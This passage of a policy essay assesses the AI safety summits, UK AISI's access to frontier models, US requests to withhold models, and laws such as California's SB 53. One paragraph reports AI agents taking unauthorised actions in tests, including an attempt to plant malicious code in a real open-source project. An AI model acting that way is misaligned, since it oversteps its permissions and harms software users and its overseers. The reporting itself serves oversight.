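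| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | Press reports; the institute's director acknowledged the lack of access |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not | Press reports of a White House request |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Models this capable drew the US government's attention. On 12 June it barred non-US nationals from using Anthropic's next models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but lifted the order less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

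In September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given UK AISI Mythos 5.1 before launch, although comparable American organisations had received it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the newspaper's statement that this was the first major model withheld from the institute before launch. That is unlikely to be true if Politico's account of 2024 was even partly accurate, but this was the first known refusal since access had become routine.

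Anthropic gave no public reason. In its launch announcement, it said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. British officials suspected that American companies were turning protectionist to stay in line with the Trump administration.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations, which may have affected British testing of the next model. In July, before the pause, UK AISI had recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs, 17 of them by agents running on Mythos 5. One agent had tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. No one has confirmed a connection.

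A better-supported explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. If so, it probably covered Mythos 5.1, though neither Anthropic nor the White House has said so. The British test of GPT-6 Astra fits this policy if the American review was already finished.

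The request also reportedly covered the models both companies launched on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) calls the request the second blow to the institute in a month. OpenAI declined to comment, so there is no public confirmation of what it held back.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) adds that neither the White House nor the companies immediately responded to questions. The reversal removes Washington's objection, but each company still decides whether to share a model.

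The episode is a fairly direct test of the Bletchley statement, in which the American and British signers agreed to collaborate on testing. Testing continued for almost three years, through changes of government in both countries. Then the American government asked for a halt, and at least one company seems to have complied. The request did not clearly contradict the statement, because the statement gave home governments the leading role.

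### From promise to law

Safety frameworks, unlike access, have partly become a legal requirement. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and explain why it made the change, and breaking the law can cost up to $1 million per violation. These requirements clearly overlap with the Seoul commitments, including the rule about explaining changes.

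The Californian law, SB 53, probably did not originate in Seoul. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, had introduced an earlier bill in February 2024, three months before the summit, that would have required developers to write and follow safety protocols. Newsom vetoed that bill. The findings in SB 53 cite industry practice, noting that major developers already publish frameworks but report unevenly. The Seoul deadline seems to have pushed several companies to publish, so the summit may have helped the law indirectly, since it is easier to pass a law requiring what most of the large companies already do.

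The timing of events in Europe gives even less reason to credit Seoul. The EU AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks from the most capable models can't have come from the Seoul commitments, because negotiators settled the Act's main content in December 2023 and member states gave final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the summit opened. Seoul may have influenced the form of the Code of Practice, which spells out how to meet that duty. The Code came in July 2025, and signatories to its safety chapter need a framework much like the ones companies had published by then. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

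Britain has no equivalent law. In July 2025 a minister, asked about compulsory pre-deployment tests, promised AI legislation but did not say it would include them. A year later Narayan defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out a law. That month the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it found harm. The institute argued that UK AISI has world-class technical ability but depends on companies' goodwill, and that no regulator has to act on AISI's findings, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

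A British law requiring companies to allow testing would close the gap left by the Bletchley text, at least for models on sale in Britain. But in September such a law could hardly have reached Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. It might have reached Fable 5.1, the generally available version of the same underlying model, but if the US government had still objected, Anthropic would have had to either defy it or keep the model out of Britain.

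## How analysts, campaigners and company leaders judge the summits

Analysts disagree about the summits largely because they expect different things of them. The summits produced none of the binding rules that some analysts look for, but they did produce some of what others look for, namely institutions and a shared account of the science. Several of those judging the summits also helped to organise them or signed the texts, so they have an interest in how the summits are seen.

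### Binding rules or lasting institutions

In *The AI Governance Arms Race*, Csernatoni (2024) complained of "AI summit pageantry", her term for high-profile gatherings that often end in symbolic declarations and voluntary promises. She works at Carnegie Europe, part of the American think tank the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. She judges summits by a demanding standard, which is that they should lead to binding international agreements. Neither Bletchley nor Seoul produced a binding agreement to pause high-risk AI development, though she accepted that the Bletchley Declaration had never aimed at enforceable rules.

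She also warned that voluntary rules would let companies choose which ones to follow, and that the Paris summit might push safety aside for economic growth. The uneven audit scores fit the first warning, and the second came true four months later. But her essay also gives reason to doubt that binding rules would have done much better. She says the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which she describes as the first legally binding treaty of its kind, lacks a robust mechanism for reporting and enforcing compliance.

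Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) is more concerned with speed. The London think tank accepts that each summit made some progress, but argues that non-binding efforts look small compared with accelerating technology and growing international tension. It expects solutions to come from smaller expert or regional meetings. One of its examples of a better venue, the International AI Safety Report, exists because of the Bletchley summit, though Bletchley was itself closer to the small meetings Chatham House prefers. Chatham House published the piece while the New Delhi summit was still under way, with its own staff attending, so its view of that summit was a forecast.

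A week after Bletchley, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, called the summit's progress "nothing less than a major diplomatic achievement" in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023). He pointed to the British and American safety institutes, the scientific panel under Bengio and an agreement on testing, and thought the trust built between participants mattered about as much. He also disclosed that Carnegie staff had worked with the British government on parts of the summit. They had argued for an expert panel and for testing models before release, and advised on an institute, so he was praising much of what his own organisation had asked for.

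He was wrong to write that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had signed the joint commitment on testing. All four had signed the Bletchley Declaration but not the separate testing statement, so the broad coalition he admired had agreed only to the vaguer text.

Gill used a more modest standard in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government, a British think tank. He compared the results with what people could reasonably have expected two weeks earlier, and put them at the upper end of that range. He also thought that technical and commercial forces, not political ones, drove AI's development, so a summit could succeed by his standard and still change little about what companies do.

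Just before the Paris summit, a group led by Oxford researchers published a longer defence of the series, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025). They credited the series' early results to its format, regular schedule and ability to get concrete commitments. They gave the example of Seoul, where the companies' frameworks were due by the next summit. The cluster of frameworks around the Paris summit supports this account.

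Velasco and colleagues worried that the summit series would lose focus. To give it a firmer structure, they recommended a small, semi-permanent secretariat, hosts chosen two years ahead, and two tracks, one for leading AI states and companies on the governance of advanced AI and a broader one on its public benefits. The group had some interest in judging the summits favourably. Representatives of past summit organisers joined its workshop, and its thirty authors include two Google DeepMind employees as well as Bengio, whose report they list among the summits' successes.

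Csernatoni and the Oxford group agree that the promises are voluntary and that the present arrangement is too loose, but they differ over whether the promises count as a result. Neither view quite settles whether the declarations changed anyone's conduct, because signers may follow a voluntary text and governments may build an institute without a summit.

### Safety advocates on Paris and New Delhi

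Laura Caroli wrote in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* that many civil society groups that had been enthusiastic after Bletchley were very disappointed by Paris. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the declaration, which it considered vague and unambitious. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* accused Macron of turning a safety summit into a showcase for French technology companies. These critics wanted progress on severe risks from frontier models. The British government's objection partly matched theirs. According to CSIS, a spokesperson told the Financial Times that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on harder questions of national security.

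Caroli also noted that many of the companies had complied with the Seoul commitments, but none presented its framework at the summit that served as the deadline. They showed off new products instead, and the frameworks received little scrutiny there. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits.

Other assessments were more favourable. Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit*, whose writer sat on the summit's steering committee, welcomed the wider agenda because it prompted a week of side events with thousands of participants. *The Paris Summit*, from the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, still described the series as the best hope for international coordination on AI regulation and safety.

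Before the New Delhi summit, Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect, who had also worked on the Oxford paper, told Transformer he was worried about "a dilution of what was started at Bletchley". Lucia Velasco asked what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss national security with a country at the other end of AI development. The summit's outcome did not reassure safety researchers. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the declaration as mostly aspirational language taken from past UN resolutions.

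*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts 15 references to AI safety in the main declaration from Bletchley, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in Paris's and none in New Delhi's. The researchers work at Carnegie India, which helped organise a side event at the New Delhi summit. They still regard that summit as a success, because the long list of signers convinced them that a country from the Global South could set the terms of a major technology negotiation and win broad support. That support is a real diplomatic result, but it is weak evidence of what the signers will do.

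Some safety advocates accept part of this argument. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society told Transformer that the AI safety field had done a poor job of including the Global South. Another governance expert, whom Transformer did not name, thought the main thing was to keep the series going, so that a forum would exist if something went badly wrong. This might be the best reason to hold a summit that produces little agreement, but nobody can test it until a crisis happens.

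### Did companies capture the agenda?

Civil society groups and AI ethics researchers also object to who decides what the summits discuss. Alanoca and Okolo report that organisers at New Delhi kept civil society organisations out of the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of large technology companies attended. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science policy director, raised this on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had put in a distant room in the last session of the last day. She also noted that the summit clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan.

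The journalist Karen Hao, on the same panel, warned that companies were gaining control over the meaning of words such as "sovereignty" and "regulation". She thought OpenAI's Sam Altman supported only cosmetic regulation that leaned towards voluntary standards.

Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, describe a "participation paradox" in which organisers increasingly invite civil society to speak but rarely let it set the agenda or take part in decisions. They add that the series has no formal way to track whether signers keep their promises from one summit to the next. Their own organisations ran a side event in New Delhi for more than 400 people and want a larger role, but they are right about the lack of tracking, which is why outside groups have had to do the auditing.

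The organisers have a reasonable reply. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) reports that S. Krishnan, a senior Indian official, described opening the New Delhi summit to the public as a deliberate effort to democratise it. Hickok and colleagues acknowledge that India also included civil society sessions in the main programme. Some side events, such as AI Safety Connect and the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium, have become more established forums for people with little influence on the official agenda. Still, the Brookings paper describes the summit as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Its writers took part in the summit and released a report alongside the event.

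The critics make a stronger case that access was unequal than that companies captured the process. To show that companies shaped the declaration, they would need drafts or accounts from negotiators, but they rely mostly on the programme and on who attended. The declaration's support for voluntary industry measures suits the companies, but it also suits the US government, which repeated in New Delhi that it rejects global governance of AI.

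### What company leaders asked for and what they signed

Leaders of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have asked governments for more than any summit text required of their companies. Meta's leaders initially took the opposite position.

At Bletchley, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described company safety policies as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. He hoped governments would turn the best parts of these policies into testing and auditing regimes with real oversight (*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*). A year later, at a US government meeting on AI safety in San Francisco, he said "we absolutely have to make the testing mandatory", though he called for care in how this was done, according to The Edge Singapore.

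Amodei called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement published by Anthropic. He welcomed the companies' safety plans but wanted governments to enforce transparency about them. His speech at the New Delhi summit covered autonomous behaviour by AI models, misuse and economic displacement, according to Outlook Business' *India Has Central Role to Play Amid Challenges Around AI's Potential Misuse*. In an interview four months later, transcribed in The Wire's *'Narendra Modi Suddenly Telling Everyone to Hold Hands'*, he described that summit and all such events with heads of state as "extremely disorganised".

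Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, changed his mind about who should regulate AI. A week before Bletchley, he suggested starting with something like the UN's climate science panel (Milmo, 2023, *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*). Bengio's report comes close to this. It is the nearest any summit came to granting a company leader's request, although Carnegie and others had been making the same case. In Paris, Hassabis said that regulation "has to be international" but that countries seemed to be cooperating less (Axios, 2025, *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*). In New Delhi, he asked for "smart regulation" of "the real risks" in a BBC interview carried by MyJoyOnline.

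By July 2026 Hassabis wanted an American body to test AI models. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a plan modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates Wall Street under government supervision. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, every frontier model, including foreign ones, would have to pass them before deployment in the US. By then Amodei had also called for an agency that could block unsafe models, similar to the American aviation regulator.

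Altman told the New Delhi summit that the world "urgently" needed to regulate AI, according to AFP's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026). He suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, an idea OpenAI first raised in 2023.

By contrast, just before Bletchley, Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, compared fears of AI to earlier "moral panic" about video games and bicycles and warned against premature regulation (Hogg, 2023, *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*). Clegg and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, also argued for optimism about AI at the summit, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. Six months later, Meta signed the Seoul commitments. Either the company had changed its views considerably or, perhaps more likely, it did not expect the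 commitments to burden it much.

At New Delhi, thirteen developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to publish anonymised findings about how people use their systems and to improve testing in underrepresented languages. Anthropic had begun publishing such findings a year earlier, in the week of the Paris summit. OpenAI signed these commitments at the same summit where Altman asked for an international agency.

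There are innocent explanations for this gap. Companies can sign only what governments put in front of them, and a law would bind their competitors too, unlike a voluntary promise. But companies also risk little by calling for an international regulator when the US government has ruled one out. Public statements can't show which explanation is right, and how each company lobbied on actual bills would be better evidence. Companies differ even on voluntary texts. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call in November 2026, but Google did not, although Hassabis had proposed compulsory testing four months earlier.

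### Which claims can be checked

Analysts, campaigners and company leaders cannot observe what would have happened without the summits, although insiders may know more than they publish. Velasco and colleagues, for instance, say that the summits "empowered internal safety teams" at AI companies. If they are right, the summits did influence companies, but only people inside those companies could confirm it. Two of the paper's authors worked at one such company, which makes them better informed than most people who assess the summits, but also less independent.

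The experts sometimes disagree even on simpler facts that can be checked. Alanoca and Okolo put attendance at New Delhi at 600,000, double the figure in the other Brookings article. Other accounts differ only in tone. Caroli wrote that "many" Seoul signers had complied, and IAPS wrote a year later that "several" had yet to publish a framework. METR's count is consistent with both.

Judgments of a summit are more useful when the criteria are set beforehand. A month before the Paris summit, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues set three tests in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*: that the series had a future, that senior American and Chinese figures took part, and that work on the main safety commitments continued. The series continued. Vice President JD Vance attended, but the United States did not sign the declaration, while China did. Progress on safety was mixed, as companies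 produced new frameworks but ministers proposed no thresholds.

The New Delhi company commitments can be checked in a similar way. According to The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory*, the companies are to publish their usage findings by the next summit. That summit is in Geneva in 2027, and by then anyone will be able to see which of the thirteen did so. The most informative cases will be the companies that had published nothing similar before they signed.
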